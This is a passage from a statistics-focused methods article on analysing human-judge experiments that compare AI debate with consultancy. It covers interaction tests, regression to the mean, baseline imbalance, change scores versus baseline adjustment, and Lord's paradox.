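Both versions of the paper also report that debate helped mainstream judges most. Their accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher after a debate than after a consultancy (71.1% against 55.9%, *p* < 0.01). For sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points (69.0% against 64.3%, *p* = 0.2). These p-values test each advantage separately. Showing that the benefit differed between the groups would require a test of the interaction, which is the difference between the two advantages.

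The interaction is 15.2 − 4.7, or about 10.4 points when calculated from the unrounded values. Its standard error combines the standard errors of all four accuracies and is about 6.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from −2 to +23 points (*p* ≈ 0.10). This calculation again treats the sessions as independent, which makes the interval too narrow.

Rahman and colleagues tested the interaction with a logistic regression, which works with odds (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) instead of percentages. For mainstream judges, the odds of a correct answer were 165/67 = 2.46 after debate and 127/100 = 1.27 after consultancy, so debate multiplied the odds by 1.94. For sceptics, the odds were 149/67 = 2.22 after debate and 142/79 = 1.80 after consultancy, a factor of 1.24. The ratio of the two factors is about 1.57. The published estimate is 1.55 (95% interval 0.87 to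 2.74, *p* = 0.13), from a model that also allows for differences between individual judges and for their experience with AI.

The interval includes a ratio of 1, which would mean that debate helped both groups equally, and a ratio of 2.7, which would be a large difference in favour of mainstream judges. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether debate helped one group more than the other, and the abstract emphasises mainstream judges more strongly than the evidence supports. Even a significant interaction would not prove that beliefs about COVID-19 caused the difference, since the two groups probably also differed in other ways, such as their politics.

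Interactions are usually much harder to detect than overall effects. With two equal subgroups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes four times as many judges. Judging by the width of its interval, this study had 80% power only for a ratio of about 2.3 or more.

Whether a protocol appears to help some judges more than others can also depend on the scale. If it doubles everyone's odds of being right, judges who start at 50% rise by 17 points to 67%, while judges who start at 90% rise by only 5 points to 95%. There is an interaction in percentage points but not in odds ratios. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

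An unplanned split of the data can produce a significant result in an experiment with no significant overall effect. In Study 2 by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4's research guidance made no significant difference to accuracy overall (*p* = 0.19). The researchers had collected the data in two waves and also analysed each separately. Judges with the guidance did significantly worse in the first wave (72% against 74%, *p* = 0.027) and slightly better in the second (75% against 74%, *p* = 0.54). Recchia and colleagues rightly label this analysis exploratory. Even if the guidance had no effect at all, there would be an almost 10% chance of a significant result in at least one of two independent waves. Claiming that the guidance did harm only in the first wave would require a test of the difference between the waves.

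### Judges who were unsure at first

Studies also commonly group judges by their confidence before receiving help. Carro and colleagues report that judges with low initial confidence gained about 4 to 5 points more from debate than the rest, under every grouping they tried. Part of this difference may be regression to the mean. Unsure judges tend to be less accurate at first and more willing to change their answer, so they would probably gain more than confident judges even from a useless protocol.

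The same pattern appears in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where a comparison with consultancy is possible. The accuracies before the help again come from working back to the numbers of sessions:

| Initial confidence | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 40) | 56.7% → 76.7% (+20.0 points) | 49.1% → 56.4% (+7.3) |
| Moderate (40 to 70) | 56.0% → 66.7% (+10.7) | 55.1% → 56.3% (+1.3) |
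| Strong (70 to 100) | 69.9% → 70.7% (+0.9) | 68.5% → 63.4% (−5.1) |

The least confident judges had higher change scores than the most confident ones with both debate and consultancy. The gap was 19 points with debate and 12 with consultancy, so most of it does not depend on debate. The remaining 7 points are well within the range of chance, since the low-confidence rows contain only 60 debates and 55 consultancies. The debate column alone is therefore not good evidence that debate is mainly useful for people who are unsure.

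### How to separate the protocol's effect from regression

The most reliable remedy is to assign judges to protocols at random and then compare judges who gave the same kind of first answer. Among judges whose first answer was wrong, the effect of debate is the share who end up right after a debate minus the share who end up right under the other protocol. Regression to the mean affects both shares equally on average, so it cancels out. Researchers must group judges by something measured before the help, such as the first answer. Comparing only judges who changed their minds would be unfair, because the protocol influences who does.

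To measure how many errors a protocol corrects in total, researchers need a comparison group that answers twice without help. *Regression toward the mean* notes that evaluators in medical rehabilitation who overlook regression tend to credit the treatment with the patients' whole recovery. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* suggests that evaluations of health programmes use a control group or examine periods when no programme was running.

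A second baseline measurement helps when a comparison group is impossible. The researchers use the first test only to choose the weak judges, then measure the gain from their scores on the second. In the earlier example, judges who scored 40% on the first test average 50% on the second. If they reach 58% after a debate, the gain is 8 points, not 18. This removes the regression as long as the first score predicts the final score as well as it predicts the second baseline. It does not remove the effects of practice or extra time. The two tests should use different questions, because people who see the same question again may repeat the answer they remember.

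Researchers who expect a protocol to work better for some people should name the groups in advance, recruit enough judges to test the interaction between protocol and group, and report the estimated interaction and its interval even if it is not significant.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether conversations with an AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories, shows how to check for regression to the mean. The researchers admitted only people who rated their belief in a theory at or above the midpoint of the scale, so some decline was likely even without persuasion. In the second of two experiments, with 903 participants, a control group met the same entry criterion but talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, and their belief fell by only 1.40 points.

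The researchers also plotted the change in belief against initial belief for each condition. The control group's curve stayed close to zero, while belief fell in the active treatment groups at nearly every starting level, including among the strongest believers. Regression to the mean therefore explains very little of the drop. People's ratings of a theory they already believe may be more stable than a judge's first guess about an unfamiliar claim.

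## When randomised groups start at different levels

Random assignment makes two groups of judges alike on average over many experiments, but in any single experiment one protocol can still get better judges by chance. When baseline scores show that this has happened, researchers often compare change scores instead of final scores, which overcorrects for the difference. In a recent experiment on debate, the p-value is 0.24 or 0.03 depending on the analysis.

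### How far apart chance puts two groups

Baseline imbalance is a difference between the groups' baseline scores. With *n* judges per group and a standard deviation of σ among judges, the standard error of that difference is

SE = σ√(2/*n*)

If each judge answers one yes/no question and half of them get it right, σ is 50 percentage points.

| Judges per group | Standard error of the baseline difference | Probability of a gap of 10 points or more |
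|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.8 points | 64% |
| 50 | 10.0 points | 37% |
| 100 | 7.1 points | 18% |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 0.5% |

With 50 judges per protocol, the groups have more than a one in three chance of starting at least 10 points apart, which is as large as many of the effects researchers hope to find. A longer baseline test narrows the gap because luck matters less. In the earlier example, where judges' true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 11 points, a 20-question test reduces the standard error for 50 judges per group from 10 points to about 3.

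*On trial outcomes measured at baseline and after follow-up* points out that baseline gaps between groups are expected in small trials and need not cause alarm. They affect the comparison of final scores, but they do not mean that the randomisation failed.

### Three ways to compare the groups

Let *F* be the difference between the groups' average final scores and *B* the difference between their average baseline scores. Senn (2006), in *Change from baseline and analysis of covariance revisited*, writes the three common analyses in a form that makes them easy to compare:

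- Final scores only: *F*
- Change scores: *F* − *B*
- Baseline adjustment: *F* − β*B*

Here β is the slope of the line that predicts final scores from baseline scores within the groups. If scores vary equally before and after the help, β equals the pre-post correlation ρ. The analyses therefore differ only in whether they subtract none of the baseline gap, all of it, or the fraction β that normally persists.

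Regression to the mean explains why the fraction is right. If one group starts *B* points ahead by chance, it will on average finish only ρ*B* points ahead when the protocols are equally good. Comparing final scores leaves this ρ*B* in the estimate, while comparing change scores subtracts all of *B*, which is (1 − ρ)*B* too much. Suppose the debate group starts 10 points behind, ρ is 0.36 and debate has no advantage. The debate group will finish 3.6 points behind on average, so final scores make debate look slightly harmful. But it will have gained 6.4 points more than the other group, so change scores make debate look helpful, and by a larger margin.

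Senn illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd medical trial that admits only patients with a diastolic blood pressure of 95 or 105. Two thirds of the patients at 95 get the drug, but only one third of those at 105 do, so the drug group starts 3.3 points lower. Suppose that the drug does nothing and that half of the difference between the two kinds of patient remains at the end. The drug group then finishes 1.7 points lower, so comparing final scores makes the drug appear to lower blood pressure. Comparing change scores makes it appear to raise blood pressure by 1.7 points. Comparing patients who started at the same pressure gives the correct answer, zero.

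Some statisticians have objected that adjusting for baseline scores cannot fully equalise the groups, because the scores contain measurement error. A judge's answer to one question is indeed a poor measure of what the judge knows. Senn replies that in a randomised trial the observed imbalance is what needs correcting. If the baseline is mostly luck, ρ is low, so little of the gap will persist and the adjustment correctly subtracts little.

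The three analyses also differ in precision. If an analysis subtracts *b* times the baseline gap, the variance of its estimate is

(2σ²/*n*) × (1 − 2*b*ρ + *b*²)

Setting *b* to 0, 1 and ρ gives:

- Final scores only: 2σ²/*n*
- Change scores: 4σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*
- Baseline adjustment: 2σ²(1 − ρ²)/*n*

The variance is smallest when *b* = ρ. Change scores are noisier than final scores whenever ρ is below 0.5. Subtracting the baseline removes the judge's lasting ability from the comparison, but it adds the luck in the baseline score, and when ρ is that low, luck accounts for more of the variation in scores than ability does. The next table shows how many judges each analysis needs for the same precision.

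| Pre-post correlation ρ | Final scores only | Change scores | Baseline adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 160 | 96 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 120 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 40 | 36 |

Vickers and Altman (2001), in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*, give an example that matches these ratios. At a correlation of 0.6, a trial that needs 85 patients with final scores needs 68 with change scores and 54 with baseline adjustment. They regard change scores as a reasonable alternative when the correlation is above about 0.8, as it often is for stable conditions such as obesity. The correlation between single yes/no answers given before and after a debate is unlikely to be that high.

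In practice, researchers make the adjustment with a regression. Vickers and Altman reanalysed a trial that randomised 52 people with shoulder pain to real or sham acupuncture and scored their pain and function out of 100, with higher scores being better. The fitted equation was

final score = 24 + 0.71 × baseline score + 12.7 × group

where group is 1 for real acupuncture and 0 for sham. A patient who started at 50 would be expected to finish at 72.2 with real acupuncture and 59.5 with sham, so the estimated effect is 12.7 points. The acupuncture group had started with better scores. The trial's original analysis compared change scores and therefore underestimated the effect, because it subtracted a whole point for each point of head start when only 0.71 of a point was likely to last.

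*An Empirical Unravelling of Lord's Paradox* (Xiao, Higgins and Kasim, 2017) compared final scores with gains for 50 outcomes from 34 school projects in England, most of them randomised. The two methods mostly agreed in the 30 cases where the groups started within 0.1 standard deviations of each other. In eight cases the starting gap was above 0.2, and in some of these the methods disagreed about whether the programme helped or harmed. When a programme's pupils had started behind, the programme looked worse on final scores than on gains. Some of the largest starting gaps came from projects that had not randomised their pupils, which raises further problems covered in the next section.

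### Debate against consultancy with 172 judges

The experiments by Carro and colleagues show all of this on a question that matters for oversight. The researchers recruited people online and asked each about one of ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion or images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that scientists have or have not captured an image of a black hole. They then judged a pair of more specific claims before and after receiving AI help. One group read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and another questioned a single copy, which argued for an assigned claim.

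The published percentages correspond to these numbers of judges:

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41%) | 41 (51%) |
| Right after | 53 (58%) | 39 (49%) |
| Wrong at first, right at the end | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, still right at the end | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |

Carro and colleagues report that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. They base this on a separate before-and-after test for each group, the method that Bland and Altman warn against. Their methods section also lists two tests for comparing protocols directly, one on final answers and one on each judge's change. For human judges, however, they report a direct comparison only between two versions of debate, not between debate and consultancy.

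The estimates in the next table fill that gap. They are new calculations from the published counts, not results that Carro and colleagues report.

| Analysis | Debate's advantage | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 8.9 points | 7.6 | −6 to +24 | 0.24 |
| Baseline adjustment | 12.2 points | 7.0 | −1 to +26 | 0.08 |
| Change scores | 18.8 points | 8.8 | +2 to +36 | 0.03 |

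The adjusted figure comes from comparing judges who gave the same first answer. Among those who were wrong at first, debate judges did 5.8 points worse than consultancy judges, and among those who were right, they did 33.4 points better. Weighting these differences by the number of judges (93 wrong at first, 79 right) gives 12.2 points. A regression with a single slope for both groups gives almost the same result, 12.4 points (*p* ≈ 0.09).

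Only the change-score analysis shows a significant advantage for debate, and it is the least suitable of the three analyses here. The debate group started 10 points behind, and the correlation between first and final answers within the groups was only about 0.36. Using change scores therefore adds the full 10 points to debate's estimated advantage, although we would expect less than 4 points of that gap to persist. The change-score estimate also has the largest standard error, as expected from the formulas when the correlation is below 0.5.

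The two groups also differed in their general beliefs, with 60% of the consultancy group having chosen the true general statement, compared with 51% of the debate group. Comparing only judges with the same general belief and the same first answer raises the estimate slightly, to 12.7 points (*p* ≈ 0.06). Some of those subgroups are very small, but the result gives no sign that the difference in beliefs caused debate's advantage.

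### Fewer judges misled, but no more corrected

In the paper whose title begins "Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate", 19 judges went from wrong to right after debate and 4 went from right to wrong. But consultancy corrected a similar share of the judges who were wrong at first. The difference was −5.8 points, with a 95% interval of −26 to +14, so the data don't show which protocol corrects more people.

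Debate's advantage came from the judges who were already right. Almost nine in ten of them stayed right after a debate, compared with just over half after a consultancy (95% interval for the difference 15 to 51 points). The interaction between protocol and first answer is 39 points (95% interval 12 to 66, *p* ≈ 0.004). This is an unplanned analysis of a small sample, but Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims shows the same pattern.

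A simple explanation is that nobody opposes a consultant who argues for a false claim. This is another reason to also test debate against open consultancy.

The pattern also means that debate's advantage depends on the share of judges who start out right. It was 12.2 points in the experiment's pool, where 46% did. If the same two differences held, it would be about 22 points in a pool where 70% start out right and about 2 points in one where 20% do. Baseline adjustment gives a useful average for judges like those in the experiment, but researchers should report the two differences as well.

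Chance may also have shifted the consultancy group's accuracy through the side each consultant took, which has a large effect on the judge's answer. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, 84% of judges ended up right when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for the falsehood. If chance decides the side for 80 judges, the share whose consultant argues for the falsehood will typically differ from one half by 5 or 6 percentage points, enough to move the group's accuracy by 2 or 3 points. Carro and colleagues' published tables do not separate the consultancy judges by the side the consultant took, so readers cannot correct for this. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving exactly half of the judges a consultant who argues for the truth.

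Confidence is easier to compare because the groups began almost level. On a scale from 0 to 100, it rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate. The groups differ by 5.5 points in final confidence and 6.3 points in average change, and an estimate adjusted for starting confidence would normally fall between the two. Carro and colleagues suggest that consultancy made people overconfident, which fits the figures, since accuracy did not rise. The paper does not give the standard deviations needed to test the difference.

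### A debate group that started unusually low

Three further experiments with human judges by Carro and colleagues help show whether the debate group's low start was a fluke. Before any help, the debate group's judges were right 41% of the time, compared with 50% to 52% in the other four groups, including consultancy. A gap of this size can easily arise by chance in one group out of five. If it did, part of the 16-point gain after the debate would have happened anyway.

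In two of the further experiments, judges also read a debate and answered again about the same claim before discussing it with others, so their answers at that point are comparable with those of the original debate group. Accuracy rose by 11 points in one of these groups (127 judges) and by 4 points in the other (105 judges), compared with 16 points in the original group. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 debate judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. They started less than 3 points behind the consultancy group. The next table repeats the comparison with all 324 debate judges, which is also a new calculation.

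| Analysis | Debate's advantage with 92 debate judges | With 324 debate judges |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 8.9 points (*p* = 0.24) | 9.9 points (*p* = 0.11) |
| Baseline adjustment | 12.2 points (*p* = 0.08) | 10.5 points (*p* = 0.08) |
| Change scores | 18.8 points (*p* = 0.03) | 12.7 points (*p* = 0.10) |

With the baseline gap nearly gone, the three analyses agree much more closely. The change-score estimate moves most and is no longer significant. The adjusted estimate barely moves, and its 95% interval is −1 to +22 points. Adding debate judges improves precision only a little because there are still just 80 consultancy judges. The difference among judges who started out right also persists, with 84% (132 of 157) staying right after a debate, compared with 56% after a consultancy.

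The data therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's summary suggests. People became more accurate after reading a debate, and they probably ended up about 10 points more accurate than they would have after a consultancy, but the results are also compatible with no difference between the two. The evidence that debate misleads fewer people is much stronger.

### Did chance decide who judged which protocol?

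These calculations assume that judges were assigned to debate or consultancy at random. Carro and colleagues call their design a "between-subjects factorial experiment", which usually implies random assignment to every condition, but they describe random assignment only for the claims that participants saw within each topic. They also refer to five experiments, mention separate surveys, and say that they adjusted the pay as the study went on. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. From these details, they seem more likely to have recruited judges separately for each protocol than to have divided one pool at random.

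If the researchers randomised between protocols, the 10-point baseline gap is due to chance. Baseline adjustment then gives an unbiased estimate, and the intervals above correctly describe its uncertainty. Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2026), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, note that under random assignment, change scores and baseline adjustment estimate the same effect, and that researchers generally prefer adjustment because it is more precise. The disagreement between the two analyses here would then also be due to chance.

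If the researchers recruited each group separately, the gap may reflect real differences between the people who signed up. Better pay might have attracted more attentive participants to the debates, or the two surveys might have run at times when different people were online. Adjustment removes differences in first answers and general beliefs, but not in patience, reading ability or willingness to change one's mind. The true uncertainty would be larger than the intervals indicate, by an amount that cannot be estimated from the data. Adding the other debate groups does not solve this, because all the consultancy judges still come from a single experiment. Baseline adjustment would also no longer be clearly better than change scores.

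A sentence in the paper on how participants were allocated to each protocol would show whether they were randomised. Without it, the comparison between debate and consultancy is best read as one between groups that may not have been randomised.

### Why a significance test on the baseline is the wrong check

Many researchers test whether the groups differ significantly at baseline and adjust only if they do. In Carro and colleagues' data, the 10-point baseline gap has a p-value of about 0.19, so a researcher who followed this rule would treat the groups as comparable and report the unadjusted estimate of 8.9 points. Yet the gap is large enough to make the three estimates range from 8.9 to 18.8 points.

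The p-value of a starting gap is a poor guide to how much the gap distorts the result, because the distortion depends on the gap's size and the correlation ρ. With 20 judges per group, a 10-point gap has a p-value of about 0.5 and can still seriously distort the result. With 5,000 judges per group, a 2-point gap is significant (*p* ≈ 0.05), but with ρ = 0.36 it would shift the comparison of final scores by only 0.7 points.

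The null hypothesis of a baseline significance test is that only chance separates the groups, and proper random assignment already guarantees this. Bland and Altman therefore call such tests meaningless. *In medical research, what appears to be intuitive and sensible* reports that CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, calls them "superfluous" and warns that they "can mislead investigators and their readers". The test makes sense only as a check for faulty randomisation, for example from a software error. Even then, a p-value of 0.19 does not prove that the assignment was random.

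Bland and Altman describe a trial that randomised older people with back pain to acupuncture or electrical nerve stimulation. The acupuncture group started with more pain, and tests of the baseline difference on two pain scales gave p-values of 0.064 and 0.089. The researchers concluded that comparing the groups would be difficult, so they tested each group against its own baseline and found highly significant improvement in both. These tests did not compare the two treatments, which was the purpose of the trial. A regression that adjusted for baseline scores would have done so. Bland and Altman recommend that regression whether or not the groups differ at baseline, because it also makes the estimate more precise.

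Another common reaction to a significant baseline test is to switch from final scores to change scores. This replaces one error with another in the opposite direction, and the new error is larger if ρ is below 0.5.

### Preventing the problem

Researchers can prevent most of the imbalance by assigning judges to protocols after their first answer. With stratified assignment, the survey software divides the judges who were right evenly between the protocols and does the same with those who were wrong. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 38 of the 92 debate judges and 41 of the 80 consultancy judges started out right. Stratified assignment would have made those proportions almost equal, and it could have balanced general beliefs in the same way. The analysis should still include the first answer, because otherwise the standard error will not reflect the precision gained.

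Asking more baseline questions also helps if the final test is long enough. In the earlier example, where abilities vary by 11 points, 20 questions before and 20 after give a correlation of about 0.5, so adjustment reduces the number of judges needed by a quarter. If the final test is a single question, 20 different baseline questions predict it poorly, and adjustment reduces the number by less than 3%. Asking the same question before and after usually gives a higher correlation, but people may defend their first answer.

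Researchers should also choose the analysis before they see the results. Vickers and Altman point out that it is wrong to run several analyses and report the most significant one. If two protocols are equally good and ρ is 0.36, choosing the smallest of the three p-values produces a significant difference about 9% of the time instead of 5%. A study plan can rule this out by stating that the main result will be the difference in final accuracy, adjusted for the first answer and for any other characteristic used to assign participants to groups.

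Researchers can still report improvement if they prefer. Senn notes that a regression gives exactly the same estimate of the protocol's effect whether its outcome is the change score or the final score, as long as it includes the baseline score as a predictor.

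## Lord's paradox when groups were not randomised

Under random assignment, change scores and baseline adjustment give different estimates only by chance. When the groups differ for some other reason, the estimates can still differ however many judges take part, a problem known as Lord's paradox.

Frederic Lord described Lord's paradox in 1967 with the following example. A university wants to know how the food in its dining halls affects students' weight, and whether the effect differs by sex. It weighs the students in September and again in June. One statistician finds that average weight has not changed for either sex, and concludes that there is no sign of any effect. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September, finds that the men are heavier by June, and concludes that men gained more after allowing for starting weight.

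Lord thought that both conclusions followed from the data. Pearl (2016), in *Lord's Paradox Revisited*, quotes Lord's pessimistic explanation that "there simply is no logical or statistical procedure" that reliably allows for pre-existing differences between groups.

### Two answers from the same scores

Suppose two groups take a test twice. Each time, group A averages 40 and group B averages 60. The scores are equally spread on both occasions, and the pre-post correlation ρ within each group is 0.5.

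The average change score is zero in both groups, so change scores show no difference. Baseline adjustment compares people who had the same first score. Among those who scored 50, the regression formula gives an average second score of 40 + 0.5 × (50 − 40) = 45 in group A and 60 + 0.5 × (50 − 60) = 55 in group B. Group B is 10 points ahead at this and every other starting score.

With *B* again for the baseline gap, *F* for the final gap and β for the within-group slope, the adjusted estimate minus the change-score estimate is

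(*F* − β*B*) − (*F* − *B*) = (1 − β)*B*

When scores have the same spread at both times, β equals ρ and the difference is (1 − ρ)*B*, here 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. It would be 4 points if ρ were 0.8 and 16 if ρ were 0.2. The final gap cancels out of this difference, so the size of the disagreement doesn't indicate whether a protocol works.

Group B gains 10 points more than the other group at every starting score, yet both groups have the same average gain. Pearl attributes this apparent contradiction to the groups' different distributions of starting scores. Group B starts 20 points higher on average, and each extra point at the start lowers the expected gain by half a point, which cancels the 10-point advantage.

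### What would have happened without the protocol

Suppose that group B used a protocol between the tests and group A did not. The protocol's effect is the final gap minus the gap that would have existed without it, and nobody observed that second gap. Holland and Rubin argued in the 1980s that each statistician's causal conclusion depends on an untestable assumption about what would have happened without the protocol. Change scores are right only if the gap would have stayed at 20 points, and baseline adjustment is right only if it would have shrunk to 10.

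Either could be true, depending on where the groups came from. Suppose group A are novices and group B are experts, with stable average abilities of 40 and 60. A novice who scores 50 on the first test was probably lucky and an expert who scores 50 was probably unlucky, so each tends to score closer to their own group's average on the second test. The groups would still have averaged 40 and 60 without the protocol, so the protocol had no effect and the change-score analysis is correct.

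Suppose instead that the researchers tested a single pool of people who averaged 50, and gave the protocol mostly to those with high scores. Everyone's scores now tend to move back toward the same average. Without the protocol, group A would have risen to 45 and group B would have fallen to 55, leaving a gap of 10 points. The protocol therefore accounts for the other 10 points of the final 20-point gap, and adjusting for baseline gives the right answer.

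Senn gives the general condition. If *k* is the fraction of the baseline gap that would have remained without the protocol, the true effect is *F* − *kB*. The errors are then

- Change scores: (*k* − 1)*B*
- Baseline adjustment: (*k* − β)*B*

The change-score estimate is right if *k* = 1, and the adjusted estimate is right if *k* = β. If *k* were 0.8 in the example, the change-score estimate would be 4 points too low and the adjusted estimate 6 points too high.

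If *k* lies between β and 1, the true effect lies between the two estimates. *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (Ding and Li, 2019) shows that the two methods bracket the effect even without a linear model, provided that the assumption behind one of them is correct. This is a good reason to report both estimates. But if the groups would have drifted further apart (*k* > 1), the true effect lies outside the range.

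### What the baseline score does in the causal chain

Pearl decides whether to adjust by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In Lord's story, sex affects the September weight, which affects the June weight. The September weight is therefore a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome. In the numerical example, belonging to group B might raise the baseline score by 20 points, half of which carries over to the final score. It might also raise the final score directly by 10 points. The total effect on the change score is then 10 + 10 − 20 = 0, while the direct effect is 10. Pearl concludes that each statistician was right about a different effect.

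Wainer and Brown changed the story so that students eat in one of two dining rooms with different diets, and heavier students tend to choose room B. Starting weight is now a confounder because it affects both the choice of room and the final weight. Pearl concludes that adjusting for starting weight is right here and using change scores is wrong, but acknowledges that this requires that no unmeasured factor affects both the choice and the final weight. Senn (2019), in *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing*, returned to this version. One difficulty is that with only one room for each diet, any other difference between the rooms looks like an effect of the food.

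Tennant and colleagues reject the view that the two analyses just answer different questions. They divide change into what follows from the baseline value, random fluctuation, and new influences after the baseline. A treatment can affect only the new influences, so researchers should aim to estimate those. In their simulation of Lord's example, boys are 12 kg heavier than girls at both weighings, but only half of any initial difference persists. New influences must therefore add 6 kg to keep the gap at 12 kg. Comparing change scores gives an estimate of 0.0 kg, while adjusting for exact starting weight gives the correct 6.0 kg.

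According to Tennant and colleagues, a change score can recover the effect if the groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment (*k* = 1) and the treatment did not affect the outcome before the baseline measurement. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, makes the claim in its title just as bluntly in the text. *Do not adjust for the baseline value in observational studies* (2021) gives nearly the opposite advice.

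### The dispute about existing groups

Van Breukelen's *ANCOVA versus change from baseline* (2006) concludes that change scores seem less biased than baseline adjustment for groups that existed before the study, though it also recommends two control groups and two baseline measurements. It argues that adjustment is equivalent to a model in which the groups have the same true average at baseline. That assumption is reasonable if researchers form the groups after the baseline test, either at random or according to the scores, but it is false for experts and novices.

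Senn replies that a flaw in adjustment does not make change scores valid. Change scores require groups that differ at the start to develop in parallel, and Senn doubts that this often happens. Senn challenges readers to design an experiment in which change scores give a valid answer, adjustment does not, and a causal interpretation is still possible.

Van Breukelen (2026), in *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome*, concedes that if two groups differ now, they probably changed at different rates in the past, which makes equal change in the future doubtful, especially over a long interval.

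Many oversight experiments last an hour or less, so an existing gap in knowledge between the groups has little time to grow or fade. This makes change scores easier to defend than in a study that lasts a school year. But practice can still help one group more than the other, and experts who start near 100% have little room to improve.

The paradox also occurs with answers that are either right or wrong. Van Breukelen constructed data for 1,000 people per group in which the groups started at different levels and changed in parallel. Adjustment for baseline indicated that the treatment doubled the odds of the outcome (*p* < 0.001), while the analysis of change showed no effect (*p* = 1).

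A Dutch smoking-prevention trial shows the same conflict in real data. The researchers randomised whole schools, but the group that received tailored letters started with fewer smokers than the control group. Five months later, the letters had a significant effect with adjustment (*p* = 0.031) but not with change scores (*p* = 0.99). After another four months, the effect was significant with change scores (*p* = 0.025) but not with adjustment (*p* = 0.47). None of these four results was significant once Van Breukelen allowed for the similarity of pupils within a school. The next section covers the same problem for repeated answers from the same judge.

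### Why a noisy baseline leaves adjustment incomplete

A pre-post correlation can be low because real differences between people fade or because the baseline score contains a lot of luck. If real differences fade, the gap between the groups may fade with them. Luck mostly averages out in large groups, so it does not shrink the gap between experts and novices. The slope β mixes the two causes, so adjustment subtracts too little of the gap.

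Let *c* be the fraction of a true difference that persists, and let λ be the reliability of the baseline score, meaning the share of its variance within a group that reflects true differences. Then

β = λ*c*

If the gap between the groups fades at the same rate as differences between individuals, the true effect is *F* − *cB*. Adjustment gives *F* − λ*cB*, so it is off by *c*(1 − λ)*B*.

This formula reproduces the results of Tennant and colleagues' simulation. With one noisy baseline weighing, λ is about 0.70, so the formula gives an error of 0.5 × 0.30 × 12 ≈ 1.8 kg. The simulation's estimate was 7.8 kg instead of 6.0 kg. Averaging two weighings raises λ to about 0.83, and the estimate fell to 7.0 kg.

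The error can be much larger in oversight experiments, where baseline tests are short. Suppose that people who sign up to judge debates are truly 10 points more accurate than those who sign up for consultancies, that this gap is stable, and that neither protocol has any effect. As in the earlier example, the standard deviation of ability within each group is 11 points.

| Baseline questions per judge | Reliability λ | False advantage for debate after adjustment |
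|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 8 points |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 points |
| 170 | 0.9 | 1 point |

Change scores would correctly average zero here, because the gap in ability is stable. Random assignment also avoids the problem.

Correcting β for measurement error does not settle whether to use ordinary adjustment or change scores, because the correction depends on whether the groups truly differed at baseline, which is itself in dispute. *ANCOVA Versus CHANGE From Baseline in Nonrandomized Studies* (2013) shows that the correction leads back to ordinary adjustment if the researcher assumes no true baseline difference, and to change scores if the researcher assumes there is one.

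A second baseline test provides some evidence about whether to use change scores or adjustment. *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* describes Van Breukelen's suggestion to test everyone twice before the treatment, with enough time in between, and to analyse the second test as if it were the final one. Since nobody has had the treatment yet, a sound analysis should find no effect. If groups that averaged 40 and 60 on the first test do so again on the second, change scores correctly show no effect, while adjustment wrongly shows an effect of 10 points. If the averages move to 45 and 55, adjustment correctly shows no effect, while change scores wrongly show an effect of −10. Finding no effect at this stage doesn't prove that an analysis is sound, because the groups may start to diverge later.

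### How the problem enters oversight research

The simplest case is a study that recruits one sample for debate and another for consultancy, as Carro and colleagues may have done. Adjusting for participants' first answers removes only part of any difference between the two samples.

A study might also give the same debates to experts and novices and ask who benefits more. This is close to Lord's original example, in which all the students ate the university's food. If both groups improve by 10 points, change scores show equal benefit, but adjusting for the first score shows that experts improve more than novices who started with the same score. Experts and novices with the same first score are mostly weak or unlucky experts and strong or lucky novices, so the comparison describes few of the people in either group. A better design would randomise people within each group to debate or another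 protocol, then compare the effects in the two groups.

In a third kind of study, people decide for themselves whether to use an AI. Judges may ask for help because they did badly on the first test, in which case the baseline score is a confounder and researchers should adjust for it. They may also ask because they are impatient or unusually keen to get the answer right, traits that a baseline score measures poorly. Van Breukelen notes that it can be hard to tell which situation applies when people choose their own treatment.

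### The logic-puzzle study

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who get help from an AI become worse at solving problems alone, using both a randomised comparison and one based on people's own choices. The 124 participants put six objects in order by following five clues. They first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes on the task while some could ask a simulated AI for help, and finally worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object.

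The researchers randomly assigned people to have no AI, an AI that deducted 0.1 points per request, or one that deducted 0.18. Each solved puzzle earned one point. The main score was the number of correctly placed objects per minute.

| Group | People | Average gain from first to last phase |
|---|---|---|
| *Assigned at random* | | |
| No AI | 42 | 1.95 |
| Expensive AI | 39 | 1.66 |
| Cheap AI | 43 | 1.32 |
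| *Formed by people's own choices* | | |
| Never requested help (including the 42 without AI) | 75 | 1.83 |
| Had the AI but never requested help | 33 | 1.68 (recalculated) |
| Requested help | 49 | 1.35 (recalculated) |

The recalculated figures follow from the published averages, on the assumption that all 124 people count towards each of them.

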